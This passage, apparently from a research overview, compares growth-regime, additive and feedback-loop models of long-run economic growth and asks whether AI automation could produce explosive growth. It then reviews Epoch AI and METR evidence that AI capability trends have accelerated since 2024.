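To guess at a future mode, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble earlier ones. In the constant-elasticity fit, farming grew about 246 times faster than hunting, and industry about 144 times faster than farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives new doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He added a third ratio from biology. The largest animal brains had doubled in size every 34 million years, some 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy, and dividing by that ratio gives 2.1 weeks. With the plain sum, the same procedure gives doubling times from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to 4 years, which is growth of 19% a year. The two models fit the past almost equally well, so the size of the predicted speed-up depends on how one joins the curves.

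To estimate the date of the next transition, Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies world product by a similar factor before the next one takes over. The constant-elasticity fit puts the transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote, and the plain sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. Counting only the growth of the dominant mode moves the constant-elasticity dates to 2067 and 2075. Hanson also refitted both models to data that ended in 1900. The plain sum forecast a 35-fold rise in world product over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. His preferred constant-elasticity model forecast only a 22-fold rise because it placed the industrial transition in 2060, but its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that such models are worse at predicting dates than growth rates.

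In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. He made the forecast conditional on taking the sequence of modes seriously and on the next transition resembling the old ones, and he allowed that growth might hit fundamental limits first. In June 1998, he had expected a longer doubling time, between one month and four years (Hanson 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*).

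Two transitions are too few to predict the next doubling time precisely. If each speed-up is a random draw from the same lognormal distribution, the ratios 246 and 144 give a 95% prediction interval of about 50 minutes to 12 years for the next doubling time. The upper end would mean slower growth than under industry. Adding the brain-size ratio narrows the interval to between 3 days and 8 weeks, so most of the apparent precision comes from treating brain growth in extinct animals as comparable to economic growth.

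### Growth by a constant amount

Newer work keeps the breaks but drops the assumption that growth between them is a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that within a regime TFP rises by a constant amount each year. If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was a gain of 2.5% in the first year but only 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled. On this view, the productivity slowdown since the 1970s is the fall in percentage growth that constant annual gains produce.

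Output per person grows faster than TFP because better technology makes it worthwhile to add capital. If a third of income goes to capital, output per person is eventually proportional to TFP to the power 1.5. Living standards therefore rise by ever larger amounts, even though their percentage growth falls towards zero. The table starts both models at TFP growth of 2% a year.

| Years | TFP, additive | TFP, exponential | Output per person, additive | Output per person, exponential |
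|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| 30 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 2.44 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 2.83 | 4.42 |

Additive and exponential growth are nearly indistinguishable after ten years, but after fifty, output per person is 56% higher under exponential growth. Using actual US figures and assuming a constant population, Philippon forecasts that output in 2060 will be 1.59 times its 2020 level under the additive model and about twice that level under the exponential one.

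Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, extends the series back to 1550, with Britain as the technological frontier before 1930 and the United States afterwards. On a scale where TFP was 1 in 1930, the regimes look like this:

| Period | Yearly increase in TFP | As a share of TFP at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% |
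| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% |

The break around 1930 appears far larger than the others, but much of its size comes from the series switching countries at that date. The yearly increase grows ninefold in the spliced series, compared with 3.4-fold in the earlier version, which follows the United States alone from 1890. Philippon derives the British figures before 1890 from income per person, so they are not measurements of TFP. He assumes that hours worked per person and capital's share of income stayed constant, and he calls these assumptions heroic. If people began to work longer hours after 1650, part of the first break is not technological.

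### The forecasting contest

The post-war evidence is much better. Philippon fitted both models to US data for 1947–1983 and used them to predict TFP up to 2019. The additive model's predictions were close, while the exponential model's were well above actual TFP. A chance slowdown could produce this result even if growth were exponential, so in the 2023 version Philippon simulated 5,000 economies with exponential growth and the same average and volatility as the US data. The additive model beat the exponential one by as much as it had in the real data in only about 2% of the simulations, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow.

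Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, then formally compared the two models. The first author is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the constant-growth model. Both models let their trend drift over time, and each year both produce a probability distribution for TFP ten years ahead. A model scores well if it gave a high probability to what then happened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new data, turns the gap in accumulated scores into a probability for each model. They started the additive model at 10% and gave the scores only a quarter of their full weight, because noisy data otherwise produce false certainty. The additive model's probability stayed around 10% until the 1970s, then rose close to 100% and remained there until 2022, apart from a dip in the 2000s.

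The data available before 1960 could not distinguish the additive model from the exponential one, because growth had been slow and the break of the 1930s looked like the upward curve of an exponential. Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison for 23 countries from 1950 on, and the additive model did better in almost all of them. They name Ireland as the exception, but their table of forecast errors shows Greece. TFP in Taiwan and South Korea also rose in nearly straight lines during their economic miracles. The result for China was unclear because it had a break around 1980.

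This is good evidence against TFP growth at a constant percentage since the war, but weaker evidence for the straight line. Most of these countries shared the same post-war boom and slowdown, so they are not 23 independent tests. Jones and colleagues also concede that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than the exponential. Charles Jones's account, in which one-off gains from education and a growing research workforce fade over time, also predicts slowing growth.

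The additive model also lacks a mechanism for its constant increments. In the idea production function, constant increments require β = 1 and a constant research input. *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* uses a 1995 model of this type, with zero population growth, to argue that theorists should accept regular growth that is not exponential. But research input has grown enormously, and with β = 1 the yearly gains should have grown with it. Philippon acknowledges that additive growth does not solve this puzzle.

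### What would count as an AI regime

For Hanson, an AI regime would be an economy that doubles far more often than every 15 years, so fast growth in AI alone would not qualify. He notes that many processes grow faster than the economy for a while, but almost all slow down as its total size limits them. A new regime arises from the rare process that keeps its speed as it becomes most of the economy.

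The takeover would come with little warning. In one illustration, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks raises the economy's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% the next, which would turn 4% growth into 4.24%. Within six years of that small change, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

In the additive model, an AI regime would be a larger fixed yearly increase in TFP. US TFP now grows by about 0.9% a year. A break as large as the 1930 break in the US data would raise this to about 3%, and output per person would grow by 4.6% a year once capital caught up. A ninefold break, like the one in the spliced series, would raise TFP growth to about 8% and growth in output per person to about 12%. Even this break, the largest in the additive record, would leave growth far below the 30% a year that defines explosive growth.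 The growth rate would then fall again, because the yearly increase would stay fixed while TFP rose.

The two models also imply different effects from an early breakthrough. Philippon imagines the American productivity boom of the 1930s coming twenty years earlier. US output would now be about 15% higher under additive growth but twice as high under exponential growth, where every later gain would build on the early one. He argues that most inventions help later research only once, as a microscope helps chemists find new molecules. For exponential growth, those molecules would have to be used in better microscopes, which would help find more molecules, and so on. He can hardly imagine such a loop in the service sector "short of a true AI revolution". AI systems that improve AI research would create one, and the additive model has no term for it.

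### Breaks found in hindsight

Both models identify their breaks from later data. Philippon estimates that a statistician watching British growth in 1830 would not have recognised that year's break until about 1850. Neither model in the forecasting contest predicted what happened in the 1930s. A regime model can therefore fit rapid AI progress easily by placing a break at the present date, so a good fit proves little. To provide stronger evidence, the model would have to predict the timing or size of a break in advance.

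The proposed causes do not supply this. Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size or density, which gives at best a rough idea of when one will start. His sum of exponentials does not represent the start of a mode. As Roodman points out, it implies that all the modes were already present among our ape-like ancestors and took different lengths of time to become visible. A mode that doubles every 15 years and begins to dominate in 1903 would have been about 10^132 times smaller in 4700 BC than in 1903, far less than the output of one person. Philippon attributes the breaks to general-purpose technologies, inventions that change production across most industries. Electricity and the combustion engine fit the 1930s break, which came several decades after their invention. Yet his US series has no break for the computer or the internet, so knowing that AI is a general-purpose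 technology would not be enough to predict a break.

The small number of breaks is as limiting here as in the exponential model. Philippon puts the chance of a new regime at 0.5% to 1% a year, which is consistent with the three breaks in the 470 years of the longer series. But if breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, those three give a 95% interval of 6% to 61% for the chance of another within 50 years.

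Defenders can accept nearly all of this. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but still treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. The post also makes a more modest argument. Sceptics often demand exceptional proof of any forecast that departs from constant growth, and several large breaks in the historical record weaken that demand. This argument doesn't require a theory of the breaks, because a fitted curve can show how large past changes were.

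However, the precedents differ for total output and income per person. Until about 1800, world output grew mostly because the population grew, so the shift from hunting to farming is a precedent for population growth but not for growth in income per person. For income per person, the usable precedents are the industrial revolution and perhaps the 1930s, and growth after both was a few percent a year.

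## The case that AI restarts accelerating growth

Hanson and Philippon can date past breaks in growth but cannot explain what starts a new regime. Other economists argue that growth sped up for most of history because more people produced more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. This loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart it, because an economy can spend its extra output on machine researchers even if that output no longer leads to more human ones.

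### People produce ideas, and ideas feed people

Michael Kremer gave the argument its standard form in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population makes more discoveries, and everyone can use each discovery at once, so output rises. Before the industrial era, the extra output mostly kept more people alive instead of making them richer, as Thomas Malthus had described. Population grew until income per person was back near subsistence, and the larger population made more discoveries.

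If everyone is equally likely to discover something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The population that this technology can feed then also grows twice as fast. In general form:

growth rate of population ∝ P^B

P is population and B is the scale effect. Growth is exponential when B is zero and hyperbolic when B is positive. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated B at 1.22 using population data from one million BC to 1960, so each doubling of the population multiplied its growth rate by 2.3. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of curve and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Fertility soon began to fall worldwide, and by 2020 population was growing by about 1% a year.

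Kremer's estimate is hard to reconcile with ideas becoming harder to find. If land's share of output is ℓ and income per person stays at subsistence, B equals λ − βℓ, where λ and β are the exponents in the idea production function. With λ = 1, the modern β of 3 and a land share of one third, B is zero, and population should have grown at a constant rate. Even if β were zero, B could exceed 1 only if λ did.

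Roodman answers this with an illustrative model in which capital and skills expand with output, as population does, and natural resources account for only 10% of production. The loop then persists for any β below 10, and he puts the modern value at 4 when he measures research spending in consumer prices. Whether the loop could have run for thousands of years therefore depends on how tightly land limited output, which nobody can measure for most of that time.

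### The loop breaks

According to Davidson, the loop broke around 1880 with the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. Before then, labour, capital and technology all increased with output. Afterwards, only capital and technology increased with output, and their combined feedback was too weak to keep growth accelerating. Growth in the leading economies then settled at a steady rate.

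This account is attractive because one mechanism explains both the long acceleration and the constant growth that followed. It also treats steady growth, rather than acceleration, as what needs explaining. In Roodman's general model, if every input responds to output, constant growth requires the parameters to balance exactly. Standard models produce steady growth by assuming that some input, usually population or technology, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Yet US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. If Charles Jones is right that a rising share of people in research explains this steadiness, it is temporary.

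AI would restore the feedback loop by replacing the extra people that higher output no longer produces. More ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would find more ideas. Davidson argues that we should then expect growth to accelerate by default, since it did so under the earlier loop. The new loop could also run much faster, because building a computer takes far less time than raising a researcher.

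### Ten thousand years in one equation

Roodman fitted such a loop to estimates of world product. His longest series begins in one million BC, but he mildly prefers one that begins in 10,000 BC, after the evolution of language. He multiplied population estimates by income per person, for which he relied on the economic historian Angus Maddison from the year 1 onwards and assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. His equation is

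dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + random shocks

Y is world product. The first term is reinvestment, which yields more when the economy is larger. The second, with a negative δ, is the steady loss of things people have built or learned. The shocks represent events such as epidemics or a late invention of the wheel, and their effects carry over into all later output. Roodman's model gives a probability distribution for output at every date, whereas earlier researchers had drawn a curve and treated all departures from it as errors.

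In the fit to the longest series, B is 0.518, s is 0.000149 and δ is −0.0000395, with output in billions of dollars. Leaving out the shocks, these values imply the following growth rates:

| Date | World product | Yearly growth implied by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | $50 million | −0.001% |
| 10,000 BC | $1.6 billion | 0.015% |
| 2019 | $73.6 trillion | 4.9% |

The loop overcomes decay only once world product exceeds about $77 million. Humanity starts below that threshold and needs luck to cross it. When Roodman ran the equation forward from one million BC, he found a 97.8% chance that growth would never take off.

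His preferred fit has a B of 0.55 and a median explosion date of 2047. Other choices of data move the median to between 2041 and 2060. At this B, each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by almost half, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the pattern continued from there, the next doubling would take 13 years and the one after it 9, and world product would reach infinity after 41 years, in 2060. The fitted curve reaches infinity 13 years earlier because it has a higher growth rate than the recent data. With this B, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%.

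The long-run fit looks better than this, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. But Roodman estimated the parameters from the whole series, so the predictions already reflect the outcomes they are compared with. Stopping the data at 2000 is more revealing and gives a B of 0.595. Adding the years to 2019 lowers B to 0.552, as growth in those two decades did not rise as the earlier estimate implied. Roodman acknowledges the problem and suggests that a model with several interacting variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

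The demographic account predicts the stable decades. A single equation for world product has no term for population, so it cannot represent falling fertility. The loop is still intact in the equation, which therefore implies odds of only about 1 in 10^69 that growth never explodes. The date of 2047 thus applies to a world in which the old loop never broke and is not a forecast of when AI will restart it.

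### Can ancient data show an acceleration?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, challenged the historical half of the argument. He argued that early population figures are too close to guesswork to distinguish smooth acceleration from thousands of years of slow growth followed by a single break at the Industrial Revolution. If there was only one break, the long-run growth record is no evidence for a feedback loop that AI could complete.

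The error margins support him. The HYDE database, a reconstruction of past population that climate modellers use, gives a margin of 75% in either direction for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Its central estimate of average population growth between those dates is under 0.1% a year, but within those margins the rate could be almost 0.1 percentage points higher or 0.05 points lower. Agreement between different population histories doesn't show that they are accurate, because, as Roodman notes, their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. Roodman also had to fill gaps in the income data before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person falls in his series after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

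Roodman tested how much such errors matter by shifting the whole series up or down, with the largest shifts for the oldest figures. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the explosion date between 2043 and 2050. These shifts cover the case in which all early estimates err in the same direction, but not errors that change the shape of the curve, which are the ones Garfinkel had in mind. Roodman's statistical test against exponential growth firmly rejects one constant growth process for the whole of history, but it does not test Garfinkel's alternative, which has a break in it.

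Evidence of acceleration before the Industrial Revolution would be a better reply. According to Davidson, growth of world product in Roodman's data first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The 1400 date fits a gradual acceleration, but it depends on the interpolated incomes, and growth after 1400 includes recovery from the Black Death.

Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on a world growth series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. The theory predicts that regions with larger populations would have more advanced technology. This was broadly true when Europeans made contact around 1500 and later, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is some support for the link from population to ideas, but five regions is a small sample, and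 they also differ in climate, crops and animals.

The shape of the historical growth curve may matter less than either side assumes. Roodman simulated an economy with four interacting inputs, three of which began at 0.03117. It stayed nearly flat for a very long time, then grew explosively around 1800. When he lowered that starting value to 0.03107, the economy never escaped poverty. A feedback loop can produce what looks like a single sudden break, so Garfinkel's objection does not rule one out. But if a loop is compatible with both a sudden break and gradual acceleration, the ancient data cannot confirm it either, and the case that AI would restart accelerating growth has to rest on what automation would do.

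### Automating production and automating research

Aghion, Jones and Jones analysed automation of production and of research separately. If machines do every task in production, human labour no longer causes diminishing returns. Output is then proportional to the capital stock, Y = AK, and growth equals the share of output invested times A, minus depreciation. Each improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate, so even steady technological progress makes growth accelerate, but growth never becomes infinite in finite time.

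The acceleration can still be slow. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, each $3 of capital produces $1 a year, and depreciation is 5%. Growth is then 1.7%. If A, the output per dollar of capital, rises by 2% a year, growth takes about 83 years to reach 30%. Growth would start far higher if machine workers were cheap relative to what they earn. If a machine cost $30,000 and earned $60,000 a year, spending half its earnings on another machine would double the machine workforce every year. Wages would eventually fall as the machines multiplied, unless land, energy and everything else they need became equally abundant.

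Automated research adds the second loop. Take A as TFP, and let capital's share be α in production and κ in research. If people and machines combine with an elasticity of one, and the capital stock keeps pace with output, growth explodes when

λκ / (1 − α) > β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and today's capital share of about one third, fully automating research brings the left side to only 1.5. Machines would also have to do more than two thirds of production. If β were 1, automating research would be enough. The condition can therefore be met without full automation, but automating research while people still do most other work is enough only if ideas become harder to find fairly slowly.

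Davidson also argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise, given past breaks, but he acknowledges evidence against one. In the survey he found most useful, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. He discounts the survey somewhat because the organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century growth data, did not ask about explosive growth and did not mention advanced AI. Few of the experts specialised in forecasts of this kind. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

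Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which identifies three ways AI could raise growth about tenfold. First, an AI workforce that grows with output would restore the old feedback loop. Second, that workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would produce a large one-off gain, even without a lasting change in the growth rate.

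Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems behave as intended and the possibility that automation proceeds slowly. They think none of these settles the matter and most are unlikely to be decisive. But they think high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, mainly because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI, how severe the physical bottlenecks are or how fast automation can happen. These questions are more about AI and the conditions around it than about growth theory, since growth models already predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in a wide enough range of work.

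### Loops that run through several technologies

Software, chips and the rest of the economy improve at very different speeds and help one another, but a single equation for technology hides this. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) therefore model an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. How quickly ideas become harder to find varies by sector. They derive the condition under which the whole network produces accelerating growth.

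Two kinds of feedback work against the diminishing returns. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector directly speeds up progress in others. For example, better software makes AI researchers more productive, they design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if neither would do so alone.

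A simplified example with two technologies, software and chips, shows how these factors combine. Effective machine labour is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software they run. Let f_s and f_c be the shares of software and chip research that machines do, measured by cost, and let p be machines' share of production. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research input rises by 1%.

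Now suppose effective machine labour rises by 1%. Software eventually improves by f_s r_s % and chips by f_c r_c %. Output rises by p%, and investing a constant share of it enlarges the stock of chips by the same percentage. All three effects increase effective machine labour again. If together they come to more than 1%, each round is larger than the last. Growth accelerates when

f_s r_s + f_c r_c + p > 1

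The first two terms are the technological loop and the third is the economic loop. The history of Moore's law implies a β of 0.2 for chips, which gives returns of 5. In the table, software has assumed returns of 0.8, chosen so that software alone falls short.

| Software research automated | Chip research automated | Production automated | Sum | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | Constant |
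| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.70 | Constant |
| 100% | 5% | 0% | 1.05 | Accelerating |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 1.10 | Accelerating |

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation of their full model to trends in AI progress, then automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations go to infinity, within six years. This happens partly because research on chips has had such high returns that automating 5% of it adds as much feedback as automating almost a third of software research.

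The simulated date is so close because AI technologies already improve very quickly. But the six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, so the simulation is a poor guide to calendar dates. The result also relies on how well past trends in AI and chips indicate the returns to research under very different conditions.

A forecaster who expects AI to raise long-run growth from 2% to 4%, but dismisses an explosion as absurd, needs a reason why automation would stop before causing one. When F, the sum of the feedback terms, is below 1, long-run growth is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − F). If F is 0.2 today, growth doubles when F reaches 0.6 and explodes when it reaches 1. By this calculation, automation that doubles long-run growth supplies half of the additional feedback an explosion needs. The true fraction is somewhat higher, because automation also shrinks the contribution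 of a growing human workforce. A temporary boom to 4% doesn't have the same implication, since it can come from a one-off gain.

The history of chip design gives reason to distrust the example. Chip research alone would pass the threshold once machines did 20% of it. Yet engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and chips have improved at a fairly steady rate. Either machines have done well below 20% of that research, or past returns overstate what more machine effort can achieve.

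Weak links would keep machines' share of costs low. The example treats f_c and p as constants, which is correct only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is one. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, a tenfold increase in machine work on a fixed set of tasks cuts machines' share of costs from 5% to about 0.02% and eliminates nearly all of the feedback from chips. The share stays at 5% only if machines keep taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The disagreement between Jones and Tonetti and their critics also depends on how fast automation advances.

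Running many researchers in parallel may be harder than these models imply. In the standard equation, doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the world has a million researchers or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results. If so, λ would fall as S grows, and a loop could start above the threshold and later drop below it. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable once machines do the research.

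### What machines would have to replace

For growth to accelerate again, AI has to replace people in whole research projects or take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough. Software comes closest because much of its research happens inside computers. If AI replaced people only in software research and the stock of chips stayed constant, explosive growth would require returns to software research above 1.

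If the return is any weaker, accelerating growth also requires more or better hardware. Automated chip design would provide some of the improvement, but a better design adds nothing until someone manufactures it. More chips require factories, power stations, mines and construction. If people remain essential to these, extra output cannot produce a proportional increase in machine labour, and the economic loop stays weak. Firms can still expand the chip stock quickly for some years by moving workers and investment out of other industries, but this is a level shift in the resources for AI, and the rapid expansion ends when there is little left to move.

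Trammell and Korinek describe full automation of production as the case in which machines can self-replicate. In the two-technology example, p is then 1, and any positive feedback from research accelerates growth, however quickly ideas become harder to find. The less of production machines do, the stronger the feedback from research must be. If they do half, the research terms must add up to more than 0.5.

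Natural resources keep p below 1 even if robots do all the work. If land, energy and minerals account for 10% of production, p can reach at most 0.9, and fully automated research needs returns above 0.1, or a β below 10 when λ is 1. The same condition allowed population to drive acceleration in Roodman's illustrative model; here machines replace people. The condition assumes that the resources remain available. When Roodman also lets economic activity affect natural resources, output can collapse after an explosion instead of going to infinity.

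## Has AI capability left its earlier trend?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before on two widely used measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. This change matters for forecasts of explosive growth through AI research, which usually start from recent rates of AI progress.

### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI tested the index for a break using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted its trends only to the 17 models that set a new record. It compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

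Two lines always fit at least as closely as one, so Epoch used two standard measures of fit that penalise extra constants. These gave odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break. The odds are probably a little too high, because the penalty counts the break date as one ordinary constant, while searching thousands of dates gives many chances to fit noise. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines still scored better than one in at least 80% of cases, but the size and date of the break varied widely, with 90% intervals of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

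The older slope is hard to estimate. The record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 118.6 in March 2022 and 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, but had reached only 127.3 by April 2024. The older slope of 8.3 points a year therefore averages two large jumps and a year of little progress, and the break comes at the end of that year. The early scores are also very uncertain. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, a range equal to about two years of progress at the old rate.

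Epoch found a similar break in METR's time horizons, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024. It did not test either break against a smooth upward curve.

### Eight curves compared

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) makes that comparison on four measures. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch constructed the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

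Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing is a single straight line. Two allow a break. One is a line with at most one kink. The other fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and to all other models. The remaining five bend upwards throughout, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola. Epoch fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so an exponential curve for that measure means the horizon in hours grows much faster than exponentially.

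Epoch compared the curves by testing their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and checked the predictions against later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated this up to the latest data. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off. This criterion counts only errors on unseen data, so a flexible curve gains no advantage by fitting past noise. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can look like fast progress, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

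The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several other faster-than-linear curves also forecast well on each of these three accelerating measures, and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

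The test therefore provides much stronger evidence against constant progress than for any particular alternative. A slope break would fit a new regime, while continuous acceleration would fit AI increasingly speeding up its own development, and the forecasts do not distinguish between the two. The winning statistical model also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch sorted AI models into reasoning and non-reasoning after reasoning models had pulled ahead, much as Philippon dates growth regimes from later data.

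### What reasoning models changed

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two lines. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the ECI record has risen by a nearly constant 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. At 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

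The jump helps explain why Epoch's earlier fit put the break in April, five months before the first reasoning model. Two lines that have to meet cannot include a jump, so the best fit bends before the jump occurs. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, so a fitted break can come months before its cause.

Reasoning models do not account for the whole change, though. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, then by 10 points in the 11 months from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The later pace, about 11 points a year, is much closer to that of reasoning models than to the average of 6. Epoch acknowledges that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean. Within a few months, laboratories began to spend more computing power on each answer,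 train models to write out reasoning steps and rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed.

### METR's doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time depends heavily on which models go into the trend.

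| Models in the trend | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The gap is too large to come only from noise in the latest models' measurements. Two years at a doubling time of 89 days is about eight doublings, so a twofold error in the final measurement would change the doubling time only to roughly 80 or 100 days. *METR Time Horizons* reports a smaller acceleration from the same release, with growth rising from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year since.

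The size of the break also depends on the task set. Epoch's estimate of 40% used the older set, on which GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon was about 3 hours, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). But a faster pace since 2024 does not make the curve a hyperbola. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, a single exponential trend fitted far better than a hyperbola, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

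By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure precisely. METR (2026) called its expanded task set nearly saturated in its February progress report. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks that a model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval includes the previous leader GPT-5.2's horizon of about 6 hours, so it does not establish that Opus 4.6 was better. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months may be a statistical artefact.

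Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These second-hand figures are plausible, because GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours in August 2025, and reaching 40 hours 13 months later would take a doubling every 3.5 months.

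A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. So horizons have kept growing at roughly the faster pace, with no clear evidence that the pace rose again in 2026. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI reports progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the ECI. That is faster than Epoch's 14, but within Epoch's original range of 13 to 18 for the slope after the break.

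### Easily checked work

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming. A computer can check the answers in both, which makes them good targets for reinforcement learning, and AI laboratories have worked hard to improve their models' performance in them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

WeirdML does not fit this explanation neatly, because Epoch found no acceleration on it even though it is also a programming test that a computer can score. Epoch suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not emphasised. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break, and its finding is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

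METR's new tasks include some that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). These results show that models are weak at such work but not how fast they are improving at it, so their rate of improvement could still have doubled.

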